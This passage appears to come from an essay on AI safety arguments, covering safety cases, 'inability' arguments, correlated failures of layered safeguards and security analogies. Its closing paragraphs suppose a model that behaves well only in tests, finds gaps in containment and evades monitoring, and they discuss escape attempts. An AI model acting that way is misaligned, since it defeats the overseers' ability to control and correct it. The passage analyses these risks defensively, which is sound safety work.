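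Pope's figure of 99% is the chance that training a given model produces good values, so the chance that all models have good values may be much lower. If companies train 100 powerful models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one has bad values is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That risk is tolerable if a bad model does limited damage and its developers can retrain it, but not if the first failure is irreversible.

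A reader of Yudkowsky's second dialogue who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy raised the same point about ordinary security, asking whether companies' lax security was really a mistake. A bank that loses a small, predictable sum to fraud each year may be right to spend less on prevention than security experts want. The reader doubted that the strictness appropriate to one piece of software should also guide how a company allocates its money.

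elspood makes a more practical objection. Buffer overflows disappeared from web applications because programmers no longer had access to the functions that manage memory. elspood doubts that most AI research agendas could accept limits of this kind, since a general-purpose system is supposed to do things its designers didn't plan for. This is the same person who found scalable ways to eliminate only about 80% of web vulnerabilities, and who thinks alignment is far harder than software security.

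Some developers have since accepted limits on agents, as CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two show, so the objection is too sweeping for products with a defined task. It is more convincing for systems that do open-ended research. However, elspood doesn't conclude that AI companies should be satisfied with filters, and thinks a sane world would solve the problem before building the machines.

### When an AI is safe because it is weak

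Developers increasingly write up their safety argument for a particular use of a system, together with the evidence, as a *safety case*. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument for advanced AI:

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't |
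| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe |

The simplest safety argument is inability, meaning that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm. For a weak model, this can be very convincing. It doesn't depend on the model's goals, so nobody needs to know them. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it can also stop being true when developers connect an unchanged model to a new tool.

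The four-step method and the omnipotence test both recommend removing assumptions, but their advice conflicts. Proponents of the four-step method prefer a system that is physically unable to do harm. Under the omnipotence test, "the AI can't do that" is itself an assumption that designers should not rely on.

Distinguishing the reasons an AI might be unable to cause harm resolves part of the conflict. If a model can't plan an attack because it isn't capable enough, the next version may be able to. Filtering the training data is somewhat better, though a larger model may work out some of what the filter removed. If an agent has no tool for sending email, ordinary software enforces the limit, and making the model more capable doesn't give it the tool. Even this assumes that the agent has no other way to send messages. Arbital gives the deliberately strange example of a computer that sends mobile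 phone signals by accessing its memory in a certain rhythm, and adds that people can only list routes they have already thought of.

### Ten safeguards that fail together

If it is becoming harder to argue that AI systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can yet build one that satisfies the non-adversarial principle, developers have to combine imperfect methods. Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough on its own to guard against a catastrophic risk, but that ten mediocre ones together might be if their failures are not correlated.

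Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time. The middle case in the table assumes that something defeats every technique in 1% of cases, and that their failures are independent in the other 99%.

| Number of techniques | Independent failures | A 1% chance that all fail together | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
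| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

In the third column, the second technique helps a lot, but the last seven help very little. To get below 1%, the developer has to find and address whatever defeats all the techniques.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven general ways they might fail. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, debates between AIs in front of a human judge, and Scientist AI. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failures but still differ noticeably. The analysis is exploratory and based on argument rather than measurement, so it doesn't show how often real techniques would fail together. For choosing research projects, it suggests that a technique that fails more often than the others can still be the best addition if it fails in different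 circumstances.

One shared failure is a sudden jump in capability, since a technique that works up to a certain level may stop working above it. Another is a high *safety tax*, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai give the example of building only AI as weak as that of 2010. This would prevent catastrophes, but not everyone would comply because too many people want more capable systems.

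The safety tax is a particular problem for redesigns. Coral estimates that a project that must invent its own security takes at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. She also says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what its popular competitor Ubuntu does. Coral is a fictional character, but CaMeL also made agents complete fewer tasks. A company gives up much less by adding a classifier than by abandoning agents for Scientist AI, so it is more likely to add the classifier.

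To show why extra layers can't replace a strong main defence, Coral imagines an amateur who encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes, one after another, hoping that at least one is good. She expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break them all in an afternoon. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which encrypted letters with a series of rotating wheels. In 1926 its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. The change weakened the machine, though it looked like extra protection, because no letter could then be encrypted as itself. Codebreakers could rule out any guess at a message in which a letter matched the encrypted text at the same position.

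Both examples involve layers of the same kind, but the layers in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) differ more. OpenAI combines *alignment training*, meant to give a model good aims, with *containment*, which limits what the model can reach, and *monitoring*, meant to detect harmful behaviour. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison but consider it promising because it differs so much from training methods.

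If training gives a model a bad goal, containment can still limit the damage, because a firewall doesn't depend on the model's values. But training, containment and monitoring could all fail if the model were much more capable than its developers believed. It might behave well only in tests, find a gap in the containment, and do something the monitor doesn't recognise. If a person has to read an alert and stop the model, monitoring also again assumes that they can act in time.

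Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that some test environments developers had assumed were isolated in 2026 were not. Arbital recommends that developers treat an escape attempt as a surprise, even if the containment holds, and find out which of their assumptions about the AI was false. A developer who only repaired the containment would still be running an AI that searches for ways out.
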